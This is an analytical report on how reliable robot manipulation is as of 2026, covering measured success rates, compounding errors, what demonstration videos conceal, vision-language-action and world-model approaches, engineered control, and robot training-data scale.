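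DYNA Robotics, which makes robots that fold laundry for businesses, has the best evidence of continuous work on cloth. Its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. In a later commercial deployment, its robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% were acceptable. However, towels and napkins are flat, uniform and hard to damage. The company's claim that the napkin run reached about 60% of human speed is also puzzling. The robot took roughly 100 seconds per napkin, so the claim implies that a person takes about a minute to fold one.

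Success rates fall quickly as tasks get harder. Physical Intelligence tested its robots on household challenges that Benjie Holson had proposed, including using a key, and they succeeded about 52% of the time on average. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected key insertion and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. According to the article's title, the robots "beat" the test, which is true by the usual standard of a challenge, since one success is enough. But a robot that fails about half the time is not reliable enough for everyday household use.

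A Google DeepMind robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts when the setup was easy and 40% when it was messy, even though it had trained on more demonstrations of the messy setup (3,000) than of the easy one (2,000).

Most of these robots are also three to ten times slower than people. One robot took about twenty times as long as a person would to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because robots can work longer hours. A robot that is three times slower but works 20 hours a day does just under seven hours of human work, close to a normal shift. At ten times slower, it does only two hours' worth. Working that slowly may be fine for laundry while the owner is out, but not for a production line where the next part has to be ready in a minute.

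### Why navigation is ahead

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot level, and robots also haul ore in remote mines and inspect boilers and mine shafts. Navigation has come this far mainly because it allows for larger errors than handling objects does. A robot can drift 10 centimetres off course and still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is 10 centimetres off.

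Navigation also mostly avoids contact with anything except the ground, so a delivery robot doesn't have to determine how hard to press or whether an object is slipping. Simulators can therefore leave out the forces between a hand and an object, and what a robot learns in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably. A wheeled robot can also usually stop when it can't work out what to do next. Delivery robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road this way, but it is worse for a robot to stop halfway through pouring a pan of hot oil.

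Progress in navigation is therefore weak evidence about when robots will handle objects well. Navigation itself also still has limits. Food-delivery robots keep to small zones in a few cities, and people monitor some of the systems. The best four-legged robots operate for at most two hours on a battery.

### How small errors add up

Most chores have many steps, so a robot can fail at a chore much more often than it fails at any single step. If a chore has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, the robot completes the chore with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 20-step chore about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

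| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Almost never |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To finish 99% of 20-step chores, a robot would need to succeed at 99.95% of its steps, or fail only once in 2,000. By the same formula, a robot that finishes 52% of ten-step chores succeeds at about 94% of its steps, so a robot that fails half its chores may be fairly good at the individual movements.

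Recovery raises these completion rates a lot, so a robot that notices and repairs its mistakes can complete more chores than a more precise one that doesn't. If the robot repairs a failed step with probability r, each step ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r. A robot that gets 90% of its steps right at first would complete only 12% of 20-step chores without recovery. If it repairs 90% of its failures, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it completes 82% of the chores. If it can retry each failed step up to twice, with a 90% chance of success each time, it repairs 99% of its failures and completes 98% of the chores.

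A robot with mediocre first-try success can still be useful if it can recover and try again. *FoldBack*'s gains on garments came from retries. Figure's humanoid fumbled some of the packages in its hour-long test but recovered without long interruptions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a DeepMind system in which one model tracks the task's progress while another moves the robot, so that the robot can correct itself when a step fails.

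But r is often much lower than in the example. The robot has to detect its mistake, and the mistake has to be fixable. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but it can't restore a broken glass or an overcooked steak. The second try also needs a real chance of going differently. If the robot missed a handle because it mistook a shadow for the edge, it may miss the same way ten times. Each retry also takes time, and these robots have little to spare.

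Failures are only approximately independent, because they tend to cluster, for instance in a kitchen with bad lighting. If nearly all of a robot's failures happen in a few kitchens, its overall chore completion rate will be higher than p^n, but the owners of those kitchens will think it is useless.

### Results since February 2026

Some of the gaps identified in the February assessment have started to close. In February no robot had shown that it could close a trash bag. In July 2026 DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, controlling Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands, tied one in 44% of attempts, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, probably because screwing in requires lining up the thread first. Using its whole body and a different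 pair of hands, it picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%.

DeepMind followed this in November with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and speeds 20% to 30% higher. These are relative gains, so "100% higher" means twice the old success rate, not perfection. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some individual results:

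| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are big improvements for a few months' work, and they are evidence against the view that robot manipulation has stalled. They are hard to turn into a trend, though. In July DeepMind reported 32% for a dustpan task, but in November's comparison the earlier model scored zero at sweeping into a dustpan. The two tests must have differed, perhaps in the robot, the brush or the scoring.

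The most important new result comes from working car factories. On Mercedes-Benz lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 robots running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model improved a great deal after a few weeks of extra training and performed almost as well on the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). His company sells the robot, but if he is right, this matters more than the 96% success rate, because robots that do well in the laboratory usually do much worse outside it.

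DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or how fast the line ran. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how precise the 96% figure is. If the robots succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, while 960 successes out of 1,000 would narrow that range to about 95% to 97%.

The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on what counted as one success. If it was a single bracket, a container of ten would be completely right only 66% of the time (0.96^10), unless the robot or a person caught the mistakes. If it was a whole container, the robot is far more reliable than that. Even then, it fails once in 25 attempts at a job that resembles warehouse picking, which fixed arms already do with more than 99% success. The proof of concept shows that a humanoid can do simple parts-handling on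 a real line, but not yet that a car maker would be better off using one.

### Humanoids at work in factories and homes

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, also uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The task is difficult because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. If the claim holds up, it is the best result so far for a humanoid in a factory, and well ahead of what most laboratories have shown with cables. However, the pack and the connector are always the same, so the result doesn't show that the robots could wire anything else.

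Agility's Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract by April 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. A paid contract is stronger evidence than a video. But at one bin a minute, moving 100,000 bins would take one person about 1,700 hours, less than a year of full-time work. The total also doesn't show how many bins Digit dropped or how often someone had to help.

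Home robots are further behind. 1X plans to deliver its NEO robot to American homes from late 2026, for sale or by subscription at $499 a month. Operators will steer it at first, which raises doubts about privacy (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). NEO's new hands have touch sensors and can control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that the robot still can't reliably use them for everyday chores on its own.

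Accounts differ on how much of NEO's work operators do. 1X offers operators' help with unfamiliar chores, *Media Monitor* reports that they are involved in most tasks, and Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes NEO simply as a robot controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. The first customers will probably need far more help from operators than 1X suggests.

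At the current price, 1X probably can't keep relying on remote operators this much. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 25 hours of remote work, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left over for the robot. NEO is also likely to work more slowly under remote control than a person in the room would. So 1X has to reduce the operators' share of the work quickly, charge more or lose money on each customer. Minutes of human control per hour of work would be a useful figure to request from any robot maker.

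Robots in offices have also needed human help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in company buildings for over six months, but that people had to operate them remotely in many unusual situations.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. This is consistent with the 95% figure for folding T-shirts, because a robot can be excellent at the few chores its makers have trained it for and still fail most tasks on a long list. The average also depends heavily on which tasks are included.

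### What a demonstration video leaves out

Most people judge robots by videos, which usually don't show how many times the robot tried. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and the company can release only a successful try. Longer footage is much better evidence. Unusually, Figure released a full, uncut hour of its package-sorting test. Even after 30 successes in a row, a robot's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, and it takes about 300 in a row to lower that limit to about 1%.

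Independent testing would be better still, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that someone has to supply the robots and put every object back after each attempt. One way to reduce this burden is RoboArena, where volunteers compare two policies at a time to produce a chess-style rating. The rating ranks policies but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to use. The system is also open to abuse, since some teams that volunteered as judges often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

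Speed is easier to check, and the best clue is often a clock or a person moving in the background. Videos of robots tidying bedrooms often run at up to ten times normal speed. SkildAI, which develops software for many kinds of robot, showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case but changed the playback speed during the video, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

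Remote help is harder to spot. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* checked whether ten videos from six robot makers disclosed if the robot was acting on its own. Three videos, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and one had no captions to check. None indicated when a person was steering. A company whose robot did something difficult by itself has good reason to mention it, so a missing label is some evidence of remote help. It isn't proof, and Unitree, for example, has labelled other videos as fully autonomous.

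People can also help a robot without controlling it, by preparing the objects it handles. In a Berkeley demonstration of furniture assembly, the last plank had special handles, apparently because the robot couldn't grip the plank without them. In videos of a cooking robot, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

The hardest thing to tell from a video is whether the objects and the room were new to the robot. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on that particular lock. If so, the video is no evidence that it could open other locks. The company has much better evidence for laundry, where its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it. For tidying, the company trained a model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in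 others, where it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. Hardly any of the other household tasks in the February assessment were tested this way.

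## How robots learn to act, and the case for engineered control

Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding robots and the humanoids that DeepMind tested at Mercedes-Benz both run on vision-language-action models. Developers build these models by taking a network that has already learned from images and text and training it further to output robot movements. If the approach works well enough, a robot will need only an instruction to start a new job. Otherwise, every new job will need its own demonstrations, practice and engineering, and robots will spread much more slowly.

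### From camera images to movements

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe Physical Intelligence's model of that name. One cycle of it goes like this:

1. The model receives images from a front camera, a camera on each wrist and sometimes a rear camera. It also gets up to six earlier frames from each, one second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It receives an instruction as text. This gives the whole task ("clean the kitchen") and usually the current step ("open the fridge door").
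3. A pretrained network with four billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3, encodes the images and words as lists of numbers.
4. A smaller network, the action module, reads these numbers and outputs 50 movements. On most of the company's robots, that is one second of motion.
5. Like the shirt-folding robot in *ALOE*, the robot carries out only the first few movements, here 15 or 25, before the cycle repeats.

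The instruction also includes labels for speed, for quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and for whether the robot makes a mistake. During training, these labels describe what happened in each recording. When the robot is working, its operators always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels let researchers train the robot on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching it to be clumsy. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, a model with the labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings to its training data, while a model without the labels could get worse.

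### What the training minimises

Imitation learning adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the movements that the demonstrators made. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = −E[ log p(a | o, c; θ) ]

Here a is the recorded sequence of movements, o is what the robot sensed (images and joint positions), c is the instruction with its labels, and θ is the set of all the network's adjustable numbers. The probability that the network assigns to a, given o and c, is p, and E means the average over the recorded examples. If a network had to choose from a fixed list of movements and gave the right one a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

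Real movements don't come from a fixed list, and for a network that outputs 50 of them at once this probability is hard to calculate. Physical Intelligence therefore trains the action module with a substitute called flow matching. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the loss for an earlier model, which in slightly simplified notation is

L(θ) = E[ α(η) · ‖(ω − a) − f(x, η, o, c; θ)‖² ], with x = ηa + (1 − η)ω

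The symbol ω is random noise, with as many numbers as a. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture x is real movement and how much is noise. The network's output is f, and the right answer is ω − a, the noise minus the demonstrator's movements. The double bars with the 2 mean the errors are squared and added up. The weight α(η) can make some mixtures count more than others, and E now averages over the noise and the mixtures as well as the examples.

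Suppose a is the single number 10, the noise is 2, and η is 0.25. Then x is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and the network should output 2 − 10 = −8. A working robot has no recorded a, so it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction opposite to f. From x = 4, with three quarters of the way left, it would add 0.75 × 8 = 6 and reach 10. π0.7 takes five such steps for each sequence.

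Flow matching is more complicated than training a network to output the average movement, but the average movement can be a bad one. If half of the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would go through the cup. Flow matching can produce a path on either side, depending on the starting noise.

### Why small errors compound

Both losses measure errors only in situations that appear in the recordings. If a robot's hand drifts two centimetres off course, its cameras may capture a view that no demonstrator recorded. The robot's next movement is then likely to be worse, which takes it further from anything in the data.

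The classical bound makes this precise. Suppose a task has T steps, and that at each step the policy has a probability ε of leaving the demonstrated path. In the worst case it never finds its way back, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With ε at 0.1%, a task of 100 steps has about 5 spoiled steps, and a task of 200 steps has about 20. The chore calculation with p^n was kinder to the robot because it assumed that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

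One remedy is to output sequences of movements, as π0.7 does. A five-minute task at 50 commands per second has 15,000 commands. If the robot looks again only once every 25 commands, the policy makes 600 decisions, and the square of T falls by a factor of 625. The real gain is smaller, because 25 movements are harder to get right than one. The robot also can't react to anything new during each half-second sequence.

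Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough action sequences keep errors under control, but only if the system is stable without feedback, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. That assumption is reasonable for an arm moving a towel but false for a robot balancing a broom on its palm, where any lean gets worse until it is corrected. The researchers also analyse a second remedy, adding noise to the demonstrators' movements during recording, so that the data includes examples of recovering from small errors.

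A third remedy is to collect corrections where the policy goes wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, presents a method called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert provides the right action for the situations it gets into, and these examples are added to the training data. On robots, an operator usually watches and takes over when something goes wrong.

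In theory, corrections can reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. If a robot learns a task of T steps from N demonstrations, and S different situations can occur, the error of plain imitation is at most about ST²/N, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows. A task twice as long may therefore need four times as many demonstrations. With corrections, the bound becomes μST/N, according to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), where μ measures how much one mistake can hurt the robot's performance. If μ is small, the longer task would need only twice as many demonstrations. But for mistakes that the robot can't undo, such as breaking a glass, the bound is no better than it is without corrections.

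The bounds are worst cases, and robots often do better. Experiments have also tended to favour corrections, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) warns that these experiments usually don't separate the effect of corrections from that of the training loss. The benefit might therefore have little to do with the length of the task.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

A policy that only imitates demonstrations can't be expected to outperform them, and people steering robots are often slow. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the success or failure of its own attempts to improve. Amin and colleagues used this method to train π∗0.6, starting from a policy that had already learned each task from demonstrations.

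After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second network, the value function, learns from these records to estimate how many steps remain until success, and gives a very bad score to situations that lead to failure. Suppose it estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 320. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those movements have an "advantage" of +30. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 450, the advantage would have been −100.

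The researchers label each movement's advantage as positive or negative, depending on whether it passes a threshold, and retrain the policy on all of the data, including the labels. A working robot then gets the instruction "Advantage: positive", so the policy can learn from failures without copying them. The researchers automatically label an operator's corrections as positive, assuming that experts correct well.

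The experiment on T-shirts and shorts is the cleanest test, because nobody corrected the robots. A robot had to take an item from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds. Four robots made 300 attempts in total, the researchers retrained the policy, and the robots made another 300. The first round raised the success rate to over 90%, and the second mostly made the robots faster. Overall, the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. If the robots stopped at the time limit, each round took at most about 17 robot-hours. Two established reinforcement-learning methods, given the same data, barely improved on the starting policy.

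| Task | Attempts used for training | Successes per hour, compared with before | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 | 1.5 times | Over 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Assemble and label a box | Two rounds of 600, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

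The failure rate also fell by about half on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks. But practice doesn't always help straight away. After the first round, the robots assembled fewer boxes per hour than at the start.

Reinforcement learning can also correct a specific recurring error. In one test, a fold counted as a success only if the shirt's collar faced up, and the robots started from a position in which the original policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice, they succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with human corrections for the same test. The result is therefore weaker evidence for unaided practice than the main text suggests.

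People still had to judge the attempts, put the objects back and sometimes step in. That is manageable for a café that wants one robot to make espresso all day, but teaching a household robot hundreds of chores this way would be a lot of work unless practice at one chore also helped with others.

### How far skills transfer to new tasks

π0.7 provides some evidence that separate practice can feed into one general model. Ai and colleagues trained it on the attempts of the practised π∗0.6 policies, among much other data. Without further training on any one task, it about matched those specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. All of these tasks were in its training data, so this shows that one model can hold many skills, but not that it can do anything new.

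The more relevant tests took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Robots had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying up items and cleaning spills, and π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6. It was also better at following instructions that contradicted its training data, which showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 could do the reverse when told to, while the earlier models struggled.

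Another test checked whether a skill learned on one robot would transfer to another. The company had recordings of shirt folding on small, light arms but none of laundry folding on the UR5e, a longer and heavier industrial arm. A pair of UR5e arms running π0.7 folded shirts in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with these arms either, succeeded in 80.6%. π0.7 also gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the bigger arms, instead of at the angle people used on the small ones. This is impressive, but the operators would surely have improved with a few more tries, and π0.7 had already trained on other tasks with the UR5e.

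In the air-fryer test, π0.7 had to control a robot to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. Its robot data contained no recordings of this, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. According to the researchers, simply telling the robot to cook the sweet potato would not have worked because the task was too long and complicated. It still needed a person to talk it through the steps, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". π0.7 followed this coaching far better than the earlier models did.

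The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train a second policy to give such instructions itself. With that policy, the robot could do the task about as well without a coach as with one, and nobody had to steer its arms at any stage. They did the same for four other tasks. If this works widely, owners could teach robots by talking to them, which is much cheaper than teleoperation. But a person supplied the plan, and the movements were probably ones that π0.7 could already roughly perform.

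Ai and colleagues say that success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also admit that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new, because so much training data may include a related movement under a different label. This matters more for forecasts than for users, because a model that only recombines known movements will stop improving on new jobs once those jobs need movements it doesn't have.

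Physical Intelligence tested its own model, often against its own earlier models. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful experiment, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They pretrained a policy on over 500 tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on a single task. On real robots, they ran each policy 50 times per task under each set of conditions, in random order, and the people running the tests didn't know which policy was in use.

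Pretraining helped, provided the researchers then fine-tuned the policy by training it further on the specific task. They tested five difficult new tasks on real robots, including installing a bicycle's brake rotor and setting a breakfast table. The fine-tuned policy got significantly further than a single-task policy on four of them, but completed only two significantly more often. In the breakfast task, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them. Pretraining also made policies more robust. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions.

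Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy showed no clear advantage over the single-task policies. On the real robots it was never significantly better, even on tasks it had trained on, and it was worse in three of eight comparisons. The researchers later found an error in how they had scaled the training data, which may have hurt its performance. π0.7 is newer and starts from a much larger vision and language model, so its better results without fine-tuning don't contradict Toyota's. But Toyota's results are the stronger evidence. They support the claim that pretraining makes a new task easier to learn, but not that a robot can do the task without learning it.

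### Planning with a world model

Yann LeCun argues that robots need world models, which predict what will happen next given an action. A vision-language-action model instead uses what the robot senses to imitate what people did in similar situations, and doesn't have to predict what its movements will cause. With a world model, a robot could handle an unfamiliar situation by working out which action leads to a good result, even if nobody had ever demonstrated it.

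*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this idea from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist for years. A separate network condenses each image into a set of numbers called features, and the world model predicts how these features will change instead of predicting future images pixel by pixel. This follows LeCun's proposal to predict in an abstract space, where a model doesn't have to predict unimportant details such as the exact texture of a carpet.

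To plan, the robot gets a picture of the finished task and searches for the movements that solve

a* = argmin ‖ẑ(a) − z_g‖₁

Here a is a candidate sequence of movements, ẑ(a) is the model's prediction of the features after those movements, and z_g is the features of the goal picture. The bars with the 1 mean the sum of the differences between ẑ(a) and z_g, ignoring their signs, and "argmin" means the sequence with the smallest total. The computer tries many random sequences in the world model, keeps the best ones, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

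Errors also compound in a model's predictions, because each one builds on the one before. When Zholus and colleagues trained their models to predict only two steps ahead on their own outputs, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. When the final phase of training used ten steps instead, larger models did better more consistently. A planner that searches thousands of action sequences may also choose one that looks good only because the model's prediction is wrong.

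On a real robot arm, the success rates were:

| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 0% |
| Pick up an object and put it elsewhere | 27% | 53% |

The comparison isn't fair, as the researchers point out. RoboJEPA got a picture of the goal, while π0.5 got a written instruction and had extra training on data from this type of robot. π0.5 oddly did best at the hardest task, which may be because words like "lift" are rare in that data. Getting a robot to do any of this by planning, without a policy for the task, is still a real achievement, but it is far from folding a shirt. A plan takes several seconds even with multiple processors working in parallel, and someone must first produce a picture of the finished job.

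Supporters of vision-language-action models can reply that the approach already uses world models. π0.7 can be paired with an image generator that shows how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the policy then moves the robot to match that image. The images helped with folding shirts on the new arms. They were essential for moving food from the microwave to the fridge when the robot's training data showed only the reverse.

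This answers part of LeCun's criticism. The generator shows the policy what success looks like, but it doesn't compare the consequences of different movements, so it can't rule out a way of lifting a pan that would spill the oil. LeCun could be right that robots will eventually need this ability, but policies that imitate could still do plenty of useful work before then. So far, they are much better at chores than systems that compare consequences.

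### The case for engineered control

Ken Goldberg and other roboticists make a different objection. They accept learning, but they think it should work together with the methods that engineers have used on robots for decades. Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf. An engineered system divides the job into parts:

- State estimation works out from the sensors where the mug, the shelf and the arm are, and how uncertain those positions are.
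- Motion planning searches for a path that takes the mug to the shelf without hitting anything.
- Feedback control measures the joints many times a second and corrects them when they stray from the path.

A common feedback rule for a joint is u = k₁(q* − q) − k₂v, where u is the turning force from the motor, q* is the joint's target angle, q is its current angle, and v is its speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose k₁ and k₂ to suit the arm. The rule needs no demonstrations, and engineers can analyse when it will be stable.

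Dividing the work also makes failures easier to trace. If the arm hits the shelf, an engineer can check whether the position estimate was wrong, the planned path was bad or the joint lagged behind. A single network of five billion parameters may have no obvious part to fix, and the usual remedy is more data. But the engineered system needs a description of the object that its planner can use. Six numbers are enough for a mug's position and orientation, but no such short list can describe a crumpled shirt.

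Goldberg's main argument, as Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, is that robots will have to produce their own training data by working, because the internet has no large stock of sensor readings paired with robot commands. Nobody will keep robots at work unless they are reliable. Goldberg therefore wants to use engineering to make them reliable enough to be useful now, so that they can collect that data.

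In August 2025 *Science Robotics* published a debate by Nancy Amato and colleagues about how much of the problem can be solved with data. Domae and colleagues consider the question open, and both sides can cite results since then that support their view.

Advocates of learning from data can point to π0.7, which, without being told to, produced a new way of gripping cloth when folding shirts with UR5e arms. An engineer programming the arms would have had to work out that grip. Advocates can also cite an experiment by Ai and colleagues, in which removing the most varied fifth of the robot data made the model much worse at new tasks than removing a random fifth did. The history of speech and image recognition also supports their view.

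Those who favour engineering can reply that even π0.7 doesn't control the motors by itself, but sends its outputs to a simple controller of the kind described above. Setting up a new robot also takes a lot of work that success rates don't show, such as calibrating it, matching the model's outputs to its controls, adjusting how it handles contact, and making sure it stops safely. Domae and colleagues classified 21 systems or groups of methods by the stage at which most of the work remains on a new robot. They put none under safety and recovery, which they take to mean that researchers haven't yet made it a central goal, not that the problem is solved.

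The two camps overlap, since nearly everyone uses some learning and some engineering, but they disagree about what will take a robot from 80% success on a new task to the 99% or more that warehouse arms already achieve. If data alone can close that gap, a better model could make robots reliable at many jobs at once, but if engineers have to close it job by job, progress will be steadier and slower. A good test would give two teams the same robot, task and number of working hours, and let only one team use engineered planning. None of these studies has run such a test, and most don't report the hours.

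Goldberg's view doesn't make every date later. A company that combines a learned gripping policy with an engineered planner might have a profitable robot in one warehouse years before a general model is good enough, and its engineers could reuse most of their work in the next warehouse. Homes would be much harder to serve this way, because every kitchen is different and few households would pay an engineer to spend weeks setting up a robot to load the dishwasher.

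## How much data robots need and where it could come from

Goldberg wants engineering to get robots into useful jobs early because they have so little data to learn from. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then was about one year long. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

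According to The Robot Report, Goldberg uses the gap to argue, against Musk and Huang, that robots won't gain skills as quickly as chatbots became fluent. He doesn't mean the gap as a forecast. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and questions only when it will happen.

### How text becomes years

Goldberg credits the conversion to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the calculation, but the text part is easy to reconstruct. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 17 trillion tokens. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*), so 100,000 years is about right and may be a little low.

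The comparison measures robot data in hours of recording, so it treats an hour of a robot folding towels as equal to an hour of reading, or about 20,000 tokens. Nobody knows whether that is a fair equivalence. Goldberg also counts only video paired with a robot's motion commands.

### What a fleet of robots could collect

Closing the gap would take less than 100,000 years if robots recorded data faster, which they can do by recording in parallel. The one-year dataset took less than a year to collect this way. N robots working around the clock record N years of data every year, so they would close the gap in 100,000/N years. That is ten years for 10,000 robots and one year for 100,000. The roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 would need about seven years, or 20 if they recorded for eight hours a day.

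So closing the gap is a question of money. The gap is 100,000 robot-years, or 877 million hours. If people steered the robots for $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, however many robots shared the work. The essay *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year on varied tasks would cost around $1 billion in all. At that rate, closing the gap would cost $100 billion.

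The essay itself sets a smaller target of two trillion tokens, the size of the dataset used to train the language model Llama 2. If a robot yields ten useful tokens a second, as the essay assumes, one robot would need about 6,300 years of non-stop recording, or 70,000 years after allowing for idle time and dull data. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. The essay then divides by ten because each robot-year could come with ten years of simulated data, and by ten again for ten years of human video, which brings the estimate to 0.7 years.

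The last two steps are too generous. One year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years, not 100, so the fleet would need 3.3 years, which is still far less than 100,000. The 0.7-year figure requires the different kinds of data to multiply each other's value, and the author admits that this could be false.

### How large the datasets have become

Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data to train its first model, according to the same essay. That is just over a year, in line with Goldberg's figure. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a dataset of 270,000 hours that was growing by 10,000 hours a week. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that the phone maker Xiaomi trained on over 100,000 hours. In November 2026, Nvidia released 100,000 hours of a million-hour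 collection called Human-1M, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

| Dataset | Hours | Years | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets behind RoboJEPA | 6,692 | 0.8 | Robots, some of them simulated |
| Physical Intelligence's first model | About 10,000 | 1.1 | Robots |
| Xiaomi, for pretraining | Over 100,000 | 11 | People using hand-held grippers |
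| Ambi Robotics, which sorts packages | About 190,000 | 22 | Robots at work |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | Mostly or entirely people wearing capture devices |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing capture devices |
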